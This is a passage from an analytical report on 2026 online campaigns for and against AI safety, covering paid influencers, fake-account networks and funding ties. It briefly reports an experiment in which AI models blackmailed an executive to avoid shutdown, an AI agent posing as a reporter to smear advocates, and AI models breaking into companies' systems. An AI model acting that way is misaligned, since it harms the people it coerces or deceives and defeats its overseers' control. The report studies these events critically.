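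Two of the groups worry about AI catastrophe, but one trusts institutions and technical safeguards to prevent it, while the other wants to halt development. The remaining three contain likely critics of AI safety campaigns: people who want to build more capable systems as fast as possible, people who think open models are safer than leaving AI to a few closed companies, and people who doubt that today's methods will lead to human-level AI and care more about present harms. The researchers picked these accounts for their influence in debates about AI, regardless of the account holders' views on AI safety. The three groups are therefore decent evidence that critics with their own reasons to object were already on X when Coxon's thread appeared.

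These 740 accounts could supply the comparison that Johnston's count lacks. A researcher could count how many of them attacked AI safety advocates in the two weeks after 8 September, and compare those with money or jobs in AI companies to those without. If hostile posts rose fivefold in both groups, the news alone could explain the rise. A fivefold rise only among people with a stake would make the case for an industry push much stronger, although these people had more to fear from regulation and might have reacted more strongly without being asked.

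However, the sample would miss a good part of the wave. The researchers left out organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, which excludes the White House and many of the best-known investors and politicians. They also started from people who talk about AI all the time, so the sample would probably not include a health influencer such as Adams, or a political commentator who had never mentioned AI before September.

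The other half of the study compared two platforms whose users had mostly left X for political reasons. The researchers gathered about 500,000 posts from Bluesky, which leans left, and 70,000 from Truth Social, which leans right, and used a model to extract people's claims about AI from 10,000 posts on each. They found Bluesky far more hostile to AI, with hardly any praise for it, while opinion on Truth Social varied widely. They called the political divide over AI mild compared with those on more familiar issues. In the September attacks, critics who tied AI safety to the "woke left" could point to real hostility to AI on the left. But disliking AI is different from fearing that it will escape human control, and many people on Bluesky who dislike it may have no more sympathy for effective altruists than the Pentagon has.

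The exact percentages are not very reliable. A reader pointed out that the researchers' text didn't match their chart on how negative Bluesky was, and one of them replied that the work was exploratory and the Truth Social data poor. The researchers had also noticed that the model sometimes missed a joke and cited the post as evidence for the opposite of what its writer meant. Any AI-assisted search for hostile posts can go wrong in the same way. Someone who writes "ah yes, the doomer cult that wants companies to test their products" is defending AI safety, but a keyword search for "doomer cult" will find the post and may count it as an attack.

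The most useful missing evidence is a monthly count of all posts on X that mention effective altruism, from before FTX collapsed in November 2022 to the present. It would have to use the full phrase, because "EA" is also the name of a large video-game company. The month to compare with September 2026 is November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and the AI industry had no large super PAC. If hostile posts rose as steeply then as they did after Coxon resigned, an angry reaction to the news can produce that kind of spike on its own.

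## Tracing paid influencers and fake accounts

Four investigations in 2026 looked for undisclosed payments and invented people, which a count of posts can't detect. Tyler Johnston's group, The Midas Project, ran all four, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz worked with him on the June investigation. The group watches AI companies for misconduct, so it is more likely to find the industry's hidden campaigns than campaigns run by others. Its evidence improved during the year, from similar wording in January to tracked links in November.

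Only the June investigation uncovered an operation aimed mainly at people who worry about AI. The other three investigations mostly concerned other subjects, especially whether Nvidia may sell advanced chips to China, so they provide less evidence about the backlash than one might expect from three investigations.

### January: a bill on chip exports

On Wednesday 14 January President Trump formally approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The next morning conservative influencers on X began attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that could have impeded the sale. Brian Mast, a Republican congressman from Florida, had introduced it in December to little public attention. The bill would require the administration to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced AI chips to adversaries such as China, Iran and Russia, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Congress could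 then block a sale.

On Saturday 17 January Johnston published a comparison of 13 posts that 12 accounts had made within 28 hours. The accounts' follower counts added up to about nine million, including any overlap. Johnston listed the features that the posts shared, some of which are much better evidence than others.

| What the posts shared | Accounts | Could strangers easily have it in common? |
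|---|---|---|
| Winning, losing or dominating the "AI race" | 8 | Yes, it is a stock phrase |
| The bill would "strip" Trump of power | 7 | Fairly easily |
| Trump's authority as commander in chief | 4 | Fairly easily |
| Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, by name | 3 | Less easily |
| Blame for "Never Trumpers" and former Obama or Biden officials | 3 | Less easily |
| "Democrats and their Deep State partners" | 2 | Hardly |
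| "Al" with a small L instead of "AI" | 2 | Hardly |

The small L is the strongest clue. It looks identical to a capital I in many typefaces, so a person who pastes the text won't notice it. Software that reads text from images often confuses the two letters, which is one way the mistake could have got into a document that several people then copied.

The posts also shared factual errors. Several influencers called the bill a Democratic scheme, and one wrote that "degenerate Democrats" had sponsored it, although Mast and every cosponsor were Republicans. Laura Loomer, who has 1.8 million followers, warned that Jeffries could use the bill to "greenlight" chip sales to China, but the bill was meant to let Congress stop them. If the twelve influencers had each looked up the bill, it is unlikely that several would have made the same mistake about its sponsors.

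They could have copied one another, however. Brad Parscale, who ran the digital side of Trump's 2016 campaign, posted first, at 10:49 on Thursday morning, and wrote that House Republicans were "being lied to". An anonymous account called Not Jerome Powell used the same words at 5:30 that afternoon, and could have picked up the lowercase L from Joey Mannarino, who had posted it three hours earlier. Copying explains Peter St Onge's post less well, because he posted only six minutes after Parscale and made the same complaint, that the bill would strip Trump of a power and give it to Congress. A shared briefing seems more likely than not.

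The evidence that anyone paid for the posts is much weaker. Johnston suspected Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers. In March 2025 the journalist Nick Sortor revealed that the firm had paid $1,000 or more per post for criticism of a plan to stop people buying soda with food aid, and had supplied the talking points. The Texas Tribune (2023) found that Influenceable had recruited young influencers to defend Ken Paxton, the impeached attorney general of Texas, and that it advertised a partnership with Parscale's company, Campaign Nucleus.

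Six of the twelve accounts had promoted films or causes that Influenceable was promoting, such as Paxton's defence and the film *Sound of Freedom*. But many conservatives liked the film and supported Paxton without being paid. If half of all large conservative accounts had promoted one or the other, we would expect about six of any twelve to have done so by chance.

Two of the six, Wall Street Mav and Defiant L's, had labelled their posts about another film, *Homestead*, as a paid partnership, so they do take money for posts and disclosed it in that case. Defiant L's has a less clear record on politics. According to The Bulwark, its anonymous operator wrote "The L is on me this time" after another user suggested that a set of posts about India might be paid propaganda. The operator didn't say what the apology was for.

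Johnston acknowledged he couldn't show that Influenceable, or anyone else, had paid for the posts about the bill. Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine influencers he could contact did not reply, but he wrote to them on Friday night and published the next day, so their silence means little. Loomer has always denied taking money for her posts. On the day the article came out, Mast nevertheless accused Nvidia of using "paid minions".

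Nvidia had an obvious motive, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the bill and the company stood to lose billions of dollars in sales. The White House had a motive too. David Sacks, then its adviser on AI, shared Wall Street Mav's post on the first day with the comment "Correct". Influencers who support Trump might well have defended his decision without pay if someone in his circle had sent them a page of arguments.

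AI safety was barely a target. In the passages Johnston quotes, nobody mentions effective altruism, and only Loomer mentions an AI company that campaigns on safety. She listed Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the bill's supporters, alongside Never Trumpers and former Biden staff. Still, eight months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, prominent influencers were already attacking an AI bill on a single day with what looks like borrowed text.

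### June: accounts run by a contractor

The next investigation was into Build American AI, the dark-money group attached to the super PAC Leading the Future. It followed two discoveries about the group's contractors.

In February PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, received an email signed by Michael Chen, supposedly a reporter for a site called The Wire by Acutus. It asked for comment for an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". According to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, which draws on Model Republic's reporting, Chen was an AI agent and AI had generated almost the whole site. PauseAI adds that the trail of ownership appears to lead back to OpenAI, a serious accusation that it words only tentatively.

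That spring, according to Obsolete, Johnston found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that it hadn't known about the platform, which a vendor had apparently used without permission, and that it had ended the relationship.

A week later, in May, Lorenz reported in WIRED on an offer she had received herself. Marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat to Americans. SM4, the agency that approached Lorenz, was running the campaign for Build American AI and told her that it reported directly to Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two heads. An offer like this is good evidence because it includes a price, a message and the client's name. The videos were not about effective altruists or AI safety, though fear of China is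 a common argument against slowing AI down.

In June Lorenz and Johnston linked Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X that appeared to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" attacked people who fear AI, and "John Doomer" pretended to be one of them. John Doomer claimed that the apocalypse was less than 12 months away, called supporters of AI "organic drone[s]", and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' cooling systems. He once replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the phrase "we don't call 911". Two weeks later someone attacked Sam Altman's property. People associated with the super PAC then blamed that kind of language for the attacks on Altman.

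The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* makes the harshest charge about these accounts. The project campaigns against large technology companies, and its headline is somewhat overstated. The post uses "We don't call 911", a familiar slogan from American signs warning burglars that the owner is armed, so it is closer to a threat than to a call for others to attack anyone. Some of John Doomer's other posts, like the one about dryer lint, are absurd enough that readers may have taken the account for a parody. But a picture of a rifle isn't obviously a joke, and a parody is still inauthentic if its author hides that a political group is paying for it.

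Build American AI then admitted that one of its vendors was behind the accounts. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the admission came days after OpenAI published standards for political advocacy on AI, in which it told groups not to use astroturfing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future. The director of Build American AI had listed OpenAI among his group's funders in a text message in May, but OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that OpenAI gave any money.

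The admission is the strongest evidence in any of the four cases, because the group had a strong reason to deny the link. It establishes who ran the accounts, but not whether anyone at Build American AI approved the posts or knew about them. A client can truthfully say it never saw what a contractor wrote, but that excuse is harder to accept here because Leading the Future had dismissed a vendor over the AI journalists only weeks before. A careful client would then have asked its other vendors what they were doing.

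The accounts probably didn't reach many people. According to The Tech Oversight Project, almost no one shared their posts except Jason Kwon, a senior executive at OpenAI, and affiliates of Leading the Future, including Vlasto. Kwon may have shared them without knowing who wrote them. If the project is right, the accounts mostly reached people who already agreed with them and had little effect on the public's view of AI safety.

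Fake accounts like John Doomer could have done more harm by being cited as evidence. Someone arguing that fear of AI leads to violence could have quoted him in good faith, and a researcher collecting alarming posts about AI would have counted him as an AI safety advocate. Writers about extremism tend to quote the most extreme example they can find, so one fake extremist can matter even though he hardly changes a total drawn from thousands of real accounts.

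This case involved fake identities and mainly targeted AI safety advocates. It came to light three months before Coxon resigned, so it isn't direct evidence of who posted in September. Anyone who suspected Leading the Future of running fake accounts that month had good reason to, but would have needed new evidence to prove the suspicion.

### November: four hundred invented people

The largest set of fake accounts mostly defended Nvidia. Model Republic published Johnston's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* on 10 November 2026. A few days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that US intelligence believed Huang had had an affair with a Chinese spy. Dozens of accounts defended him. Six of them wrote, in nearly the same words, that Huang had already said in May that Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips weren't going to China.

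The six similar replies came from a network of more than 400 accounts that had been pushing messages for various clients for years. Similarity alone would not have shown this, because replies can match by coincidence during a big story or because people are repeating a good argument. The network began posting in support of Nvidia in November 2025 and did so thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit. One account sent the same accusation of lying to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes.

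The accounts claimed to belong to ordinary people, including day traders, a nurse's aide, a data scientist and a pencil artist. X listed about 80% of them as American, but warned that the location "may not be accurate" for nearly all of those. The warning suggests that the user was connecting through a service that hides their location. Real people use such services too, but it is unlikely that nearly all of some 320 real Americans interested in chip exports would do so.

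The network also supported the Rapid Support Forces, a militia fighting in Sudan's civil war that the United States has accused of genocide. Very few Americans are likely to feel strongly about both that militia and the resale of Nvidia's chips, which suggests the posts came from a contractor with two clients. Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business.

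That identifies the probable contractor but not the client. Nvidia told The Midas Project that it had recently become aware of the accounts and had tried to find their source, so far without success. Nvidia might say the same if it were the client, but others also gain when it sells more chips, including its large shareholders, its resellers and its customers in China. Identifying the client would require a contract or a payment record, which the posts can't provide.

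The network most often targeted Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who argues for tighter export controls. Dozens of accounts replied to him more than 100 times in a year. They also insulted members of Congress from both parties, calling the House committee on China and its chairman "peabrains". This pattern suggests that someone wanted these people to feel unpopular, and makes it unlikely that the posts about chips were just filler to make fake accounts look human between assignments.

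AI safety was a secondary target. Some accounts attacked Anthropic for its views on safety, dismissed concerns about AI, and opposed calls to slow the industry down. Others attacked Amodei and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued with Huang in a widely watched interview. Amodei wants limits on chip sales as well as slower AI development, so a network working for Nvidia's benefit would have had reason to attack him even if he had never mentioned safety.

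The volume was also modest. Even if the accounts wrote 10,000 posts on these subjects in a year, each would have averaged 25, or about one every two weeks. McGuire received roughly two hostile replies a week. But the network had been posting in support of Nvidia for ten months when the September 2026 wave began, so hostile posts from fake accounts were almost certainly part of the argument about AI by then. Estimating how many of those posts attacked AI safety advocates that month would require sorting the network's posts by date and subject.

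### November: following the links

Six days later Model Republic published an investigation by Philip Dowdell into Urban Legend, a marketing firm that recruits mostly right-wing influencers. He concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid, over more than a year, to promote articles about AI, and that most of them hadn't disclosed it. Dowdell found his evidence in the influencers' links, whereas Johnston had to rely on wording in January.

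One of the articles, "Trump's latest move to ensure American AI dominance", appeared on a site called Upward News and praised the sale of H200 chips to China. A typical link of this kind takes a reader through four stages.

1. The influencer's post contains a short bit.ly address. Bitly is an ordinary public service for shortening links, and the short form hides where the link goes.
2. When the reader taps it, Bitly sends the browser to an address at mycreator.studio. This address carries a code that identifies the influencer and the campaign.
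3. The click can now be credited to that influencer, and mycreator.studio forwards the browser to the article.
4. The article opens. Many of the links add a tag to its address that names "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.

All of this takes a fraction of a second, so the reader sees only the post and then the article. Counting visitors is normal for a website, but here a company in the middle did it and kept a separate tally for each person who posted the link. A newspaper wouldn't need separate tallies to count an article's readers, but a firm would need them to pay influencers by results.

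Dowdell searched X for posts whose links passed through the same site and found more than 8,000. This method has a big advantage over the one Johnston used in January and September because it doesn't depend on what the posts say. It would find a campaign for AI safety as easily as one against it, if Urban Legend ran it.

Several pieces of evidence connect mycreator.studio to the firm. In 2022 WIRED identified another domain, exc.to, that Urban Legend used in its campaigns, and an influencer who confirmed having a contract with the firm had posted exc.to links. Those links were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021, the year the site was registered. The "urban_legend" tags also connect the site to the firm. Anybody can add a tag to a web address, so a single one would prove little, but Dowdell found no links that credited a different source without also naming Urban Legend. If several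 marketing firms shared the site, some links should have named only one of the others.

The evidence about payment comes from the firm's contract terms, found in an archived copy of its web application from December 2023. Under these terms, influencers "will be paid fees for Conversions", meaning clicks, sign-ups or donations that the firm can trace to them. Kaya Jones, an influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the tracked links, also invited followers to become paid influencers and gave them a link to join Urban Legend.

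Under these terms, an influencer earns money only when people click. At 50 cents a click, for example, a post that brings 400 readers to an article would earn $200. Influenceable's $1,000 fee would be the same however the post performed. Payment by the click gives influencers a reason to make each post as provocative as possible, so some of the exaggeration in these campaigns may have come from them rather than from a client's script.

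The terms predate the AI campaigns, and the firm may have changed them since. A few of the 8,000 posts may also come from people who copied a link from an influencer's post without realising it was tracked. Dowdell is therefore about right to say that the influencers were "likely" paid. Some of the other claims in circulation are less well supported.

| Claim | Evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
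| The posts sent readers through mycreator.studio | The links, which other people can follow | Shown |
| Urban Legend used that site to track them | The older exc.to links and the "urban_legend" tags | Very likely |
| The influencers earned money from their links | Contract terms from 2023 and Jones's recruiting post | Likely in general, not shown for any one post |
| Build American AI sponsored a campaign | One post that called itself an advertisement and named the group | Close to shown |
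| Innovation Council Action sponsored others | They promoted articles by one of its advisers | Plausible |
| Nvidia sponsored others | They served its interests | Not shown |

One of more than 80 influencers told followers who was paying, so the client for that advertisement is known. For the other campaigns, people have to guess the client from who benefits, and they may guess wrong. Some of these campaigns promoted Nvidia's letter in favour of open models and an interview with Huang. Nvidia would have benefited from both, but so would investors in open models. The website that published the interview could also have been a client, since publishers often pay to bring in readers.

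Within a week, Udinmwen (2026) had presented what Dowdell called "likely" as fact in the headline *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*. The summary below it also attributes the praise for chip exports to more than 80 influencers, but Dowdell gave that figure for all the AI campaigns together. Udinmwen puts the campaigns' reach at 14 million followers. This figure counts people who could have seen the posts, including anyone who has stopped using X or scrolled past.

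### What the campaigns promoted

Some of the articles, like the posts, were probably paid for. The website Trending Politics published five of them and filed four as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News sells "native editorial advertisements", which are written to look like ordinary articles. Its piece on chip sales had no byline, and Urban Legend created its first link to the piece within two and a half hours of publication. It seems more likely that someone had told the firm to expect the article than that it reacted so fast to one it happened to like.

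In the first two months after Lyceum launched in June 2026, every policy editorial the site published without a byline was connected to an Urban Legend campaign. Dowdell also reports that a check rated the account's other editorials as largely AI-written. None of the three sites answered his questions, and Urban Legend declined to comment.

A reader who saw one of these campaigns would have thought an influencer had found an interesting article by an independent writer. If Dowdell is right, an undisclosed client had paid for the recommendation and, in some cases, for the article too. This resembles the invented cooking-video example, with a second layer of concealment. The influencers used their real names or established accounts, so these campaigns weren't sockpuppet operations.

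Dowdell found at least two dozen campaigns about AI, each promoting a different web page. The most common ones either attacked Anthropic and OpenAI for being "woke" and not loyal enough to the Trump administration, or supported the administration on China and chips. Most of the rest opposed regulation or otherwise supported the industry, and a few articles attacked "AI doomers". Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI.

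Attacks on AI safety must account for less than half of what Dowdell traced, and probably far less, because most of the 8,000 posts had nothing to do with AI. His summary groups the campaigns in a way that gives no separate figure for AI safety, so seven-eighths is not the share of campaigns that attacked it. Judging by its title, the article "Woke AI Exposed", which the group Consumers' Research published and Urban Legend's influencers promoted, is a complaint about political bias. Someone can make that complaint and still fear that AI will escape human control. Supporting chip sales to China isn't an attack on AI safety either, although many people in the field oppose such sales.

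He has published the underlying data, so others could improve on his work. They would need to read the roughly two dozen articles, decide which ones criticise AI safety advocates, and count the posts that linked to each. They would also need to check when each campaign began, because the campaigns continued until 10 November and overlapped with the wave of posts that followed Coxon's resignation. If several campaigns against "doomers" began in the days after 8 September, somebody was paying to add to the wave. If the number stayed about the same as in the summer, Urban Legend contributed no more during the wave than in any other week.

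The three cautionary articles deserve the same scrutiny as the rest. Urban Legend works for a wide range of clients whose aims sometimes conflict, so its owners' politics don't determine what it promotes. Whoever wanted those three articles promoted seems to have used the same undisclosed method. The people responsible might have been AI safety advocates, conservatives who distrust technology companies, or the articles' own publishers.

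Some of the campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, the dark-money group with ties to Sacks. Schachtel was campaigning openly by publishing his opinions under his own name, but the influencers' followers mostly had no way of knowing that anyone had paid for the promotion.

Innovation Council Action is the obvious suspect because it employs Schachtel and shares his aims, but Schachtel himself or a sympathetic donor could also have bought the promotion. US non-profits must list their highest-paid contractors on their annual tax returns if they paid them more than $100,000. A large contract with Urban Legend might therefore eventually become public, but a smaller one, or one arranged through another agency, would not.

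## The charge that AI safety campaigning is itself organised

Jordan Schachtel, whose articles Urban Legend's influencers promoted, thinks the other side is running the hidden campaign. In a post titled "Built to Deceive: How the Effective Altruist Machine Infiltrated the Conservative Right on ...", he attacked Humans First, an AI safety group with conservative members. David Sacks shared the post and called the group a "censorship power play". Other critics go further and say a network of effective altruist donors produced the public's alarm about AI. They have good evidence of shared funding and some evidence of paid publicity, but much less evidence that either explains why so many people are worried.

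### One funder, many voices

The strongest version of the accusation is that people can mistake sources with the same funder for independent ones. Someone who follows the news might hear the same warning from a testing group, a think tank, a reporter on a fellowship and a campaigner, and take it for four separate judgements. If one foundation pays all four, their agreement may be closer to a single judgement.

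Suppose an expert is twice as likely to raise the alarm if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. If four experts reach their views separately and all raise the alarm, a listener's odds that AI is dangerous should rise 16-fold. If all four adopted their funder's view, their alarms should only double the odds. A listener who wrongly treats the four views as independent can end up far too confident, even if every expert is honest and discloses their grants.

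The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, describes AI safety campaigning as an organised system in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). According to the foundation, AI companies commission safety tests, safety groups publicise the alarming results, donors subsidise the journalists who report them, and the resulting fear gives the testers more power over the companies.

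Critics describe much of the funding accurately. Coefficient Giving gave nearly $490 million in 2025 for work on long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and foundations in the movement help pay reporters' salaries through the Tarbell Center. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who fund much of the field, were also early investors in Anthropic, so it is fair to complain that investors in AI companies support the groups that assess those companies.

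The foundation is less convincing about individuals. It objects that the head of METR has argued for open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Its main example of a would-be censor moving into AI is Aviv Ovadya. In 2021 he suggested ways for Facebook to restrict Donald Trump's account short of a ban, such as delaying posts by seven days or making people answer comprehension questions before reading some of them. In 2023 OpenAI put him on a committee for a programme of ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. His appointment is a reason to ask who decides what chatbots may say about politics, but it has little to do with slowing AI down.

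The July break-in doesn't fit the theory well either, because OpenAI itself disclosed what its models had done. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, so he had good reason not to frighten people.

A grant also doesn't show that the donor created the opinion. Donors mostly pick people who already agree with them, so it would help to know what the recipients thought before their first grant. If most of them already feared AI, the four voices in the example are closer to four independent opinions than to one. But the listener would still hear a one-sided selection, because a donor who funds only worried experts leaves the unworried ones with less time and money to speak.

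The word "infiltrated" in Schachtel's title is a stronger claim, because it implies that effective altruists joined the right under false pretences. At least one member of Humans First openly describes himself as both an effective altruist and a political conservative, so he isn't hiding his affiliation. Steve Bannon and Sarah Huckabee Sanders had their own reasons for fighting the federal ban on state AI laws in 2025. An overlap in membership doesn't support Schachtel's claim, though a concealed grant to Humans First from one of the movement's donors would.

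### The organisers of an open letter

In *INVESTIGATION*, published in the conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review, Wang (2026) offers more documents than the other accusers. Wang argues that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown by exploiting the Hugging Face break-in, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

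Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, gave the letter organisational support, and Wang traces both to effective altruism. The label "EA-linked" is reasonable for Page Hedley, who leads Guidelight with Steven Adler. He has had an account on the effective altruism forum since 2015, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016, and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the movement, from 2024 to 2025. He also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

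Some of the other links are weaker than they look. Wang notes that Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley became a director. Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist, but the institute promotes faster technological progress, which makes it an unlikely source of support for a slowdown. In April Adler also gave money to Jobs and Democracy PAC, a political committee that gets most of its funds from Public First, which in turn gets most of its funds from Anthropic. The donation suggests that Adler wants AI regulated, but that is unsurprising for someone who runs an organisation for AI standards.

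This method can connect almost anyone in technology, given enough steps. For example, Peter Thiel co-founded both The Stanford Review and Palantir, whose chief technology officer attacked effective altruism in September, but that connection has no bearing on whether Wang is right.

Wang also points to Congress. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Lieu's campaign committee for 2025–26 and first among contributors to Obernolte's. These rankings count gifts from a company's employees and its political committee, because US companies can't give to candidates directly. Lieu and Obernolte led the House's task force on AI in 2024, so their interest in the subject predates these contributions.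 It is fair to ask whether the money affected the bills, and comparing them with Anthropic's published proposals would be one way to start.

The letter itself was probably "premeditated". It came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and the organisers could hardly have collected more than 1,200 signatures at competing companies in a week. But organisers usually plan petitions. This one named the groups behind it, which makes it open organised campaigning, the third step on the five-step scale. The organisers' grants also can't be why OpenAI's chief scientist agreed to sign, since neither group pays him.

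### Advertisements, creators and a refused script

The Future of Life Institute, best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, has run a much more expensive campaign. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI", 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that the institute's Protect What's Human campaign began on 9 February 2026 with an initial budget of up to $8 million. The campaign promotes stricter regulation of the most advanced AI. The money went first to Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. In North Carolina, the institute spent $1.2 million on prime-time local television, streaming and social media.

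The two main advertisements, "Wisdom" and "Hands", show children on bicycles, a farmer, a carpenter and young parents, but hardly any technology. The institute's announcement also quotes Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, and who sued over his death. Huxiu's writer accepts that her grief is genuine but objects that an $8 million lobbying campaign gave her testimony extra political weight.

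That is true of every campaign with a sympathetic witness, and Garcia was already speaking to Congress on her own behalf. A better objection is that viewers moved by an advertisement showing a carpenter's hands may not realise that the institute worries about losing control of superhuman machines. Effective altruists faced a similar complaint when they talked to newcomers about poverty before raising AI. Still, the institute announced the campaign and its budget under its own name, so it was campaigning openly.

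The videos the campaign bought from ordinary people are harder to classify. People First, a public relations firm, ran a sign-up page for construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans, with no minimum number of followers. Creators drafted a post within a common framework, revised it, published it and were paid 10 to 15 working days later.

This is close to the invented cooking-video example. The videos belong on the third step, with the television advertisements, if the creators told viewers about the fee, and on the fourth, undisclosed payment, if they didn't. Federal election rules don't require influencers to disclose payment for a political post, so it isn't safe to assume that these creators did. A researcher could find out by collecting the videos and checking them for a label, as Model Republic did with the right-wing influencers.

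Huxiu's writer makes too much of a job advertisement. In June the Center for AI Safety looked for a social media manager in San Francisco, at $120,000 to $160,000 a year, to contact creators and video clippers and "build the amplifier network". The phrase is unfortunate, but a cancer charity might want its social media manager to do the same work, and the centre advertised the job publicly. The centre is also a poor example of effective altruists acting as one body, because its director, Dan Hendrycks, criticises the utilitarians at AI companies.

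Sabine Hossenfelder is a German physicist who makes popular science videos. On 5 September, three days before Coxon resigned, she said a lobbying firm had offered her a high fee to warn that AI was about to destroy humanity. By her account, the firm would not name its client and had already written the script, including which papers to cite and how frightened she should look. It left her little room to change anything, and she refused. She also said that people pay for the opposite message, and that most such deals are never disclosed.

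If Hossenfelder had taken the money and kept quiet, this would have been a clear case of undisclosed payment. Her account is believable, but it is weaker evidence than Taylor Lorenz's report of the $5,000 offers for videos about China, because Lorenz could name the client. The client behind Hossenfelder's offer might have been an AI safety charity, a rich individual or a company with something to sell. One refused offer also can't show how common the practice is. But the firm had written a whole script, so it probably approached other creators too, and one of them may well have performed it.

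Frightening claims can also spread without a funded campaign. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI models worked for a fictional company. The researchers gave each model information that an executive was going to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Two of the 16 models tested, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately removed nearly every other way to avoid the shutdown. When they removed both the threat and the conflict between the model's goals and the company's, no model blackmailed anyone.

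Many headlines and short videos reported the 96% without the conditions, although Anthropic had published both. Huxiu's writer grants that this didn't require anyone to lie. It didn't require coordination either, since editors and recommendation algorithms both favour the more striking number. Anthropic also said in 2025 that it had never seen such behaviour in real use. That was reassuring then, but a year later AI models broke into real companies' systems, though not to blackmail anyone.

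The charge also has a commercial version, because a company that sells a product as too powerful for general release has an obvious reason to exaggerate its power. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it warned that AI had crossed a dangerous threshold, and on the same page it offered a dozen organisations, including Apple, paid access to the model it considered dangerous. Access cost $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of a word), with up to $100 million in usage credits. But US officials also considered the model a national security risk, even though the government and Anthropic were bitterly at odds at the time.

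### Who helped Jacob Coxon

The night after Coxon resigned, Elon Musk wrote that it "Seems like a setup". He later called it a psychological operation, because an account with almost no original posts had drawn more than 100 million views. By that Saturday, Musk was publicly agreeing with Dario Amodei that AI companies should slow down. This is consistent with his suspicion, since a warning can be both stage-managed and correct.

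Coxon told CNN, according to Huxiu, that he had worked on the wording of the announcement with several friends in a shared document and had arranged for people to repost it at the start. He said he hadn't expected it to spread so far. He gave Axios an interview the next day, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* noted that he had become a prominent critic "literally overnight".

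It is less certain whether a public relations firm helped Coxon. On 24 September, Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking his interviews. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026) reproduces the outlet's summary on the conservative forum Free Republic. Pirate Wires relied on unnamed sources and wrote that Coxon had insisted he wasn't working with any third-party organisation. One source, whom it described as having direct knowledge, said DEY. had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to overlap with Coxon's announcement.

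The booking of Soares matters more than that of Coxon. Anyone whose posts reach 100 million people overnight needs help with interview requests. If DEY. stepped in afterwards, Coxon's denial may have been true when he made it. But if the firm booked Soares beforehand, it knew the date, and the resignation was part of a plan shared with an outside organisation. The claim that it booked him beforehand rests on one anonymous source. It seems fairly likely that DEY. helped with the interviews, but there isn't enough evidence to say it helped with the launch.

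It is also unknown who paid DEY., if anyone did. Coxon or another of the firm's clients might have paid, or the firm may have worked for free in the hope of more business. A dated contract or email would settle both questions.

Coxon posted under his own name, and no evidence has emerged that anyone paid him to resign. Because he arranged reposts, the launch falls near the private chat group on the five-step scale, between open campaigning and undisclosed payment. It would be closer to undisclosed payment if an AI safety group secretly paid for his publicity while he denied having outside help, though the group would still have been paying to publicise views he already held.

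Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, thinks Coxon's past is more revealing than his publicist. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly received money from two of the movement's funds. This links him only weakly to the movement, since a fellow needn't share the views of every donor. A scholarship would be a much stronger link, and the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies charities' funding, says Coxon received $20,159 in 2022 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, under a scholarship programme for work on the long-term future. Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip", because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public.

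If the scholarship is genuine, Coxon probably took the dangers of AI seriously before he joined OpenAI. Journalists should have told readers this, since some may have assumed that his own work first alarmed him. His earlier concern could affect how much weight readers give his warning, because a person who already expects disaster may see signs of it everywhere. But he had since spent three years training models at two of the leading companies, which few people on either side of the argument have done.

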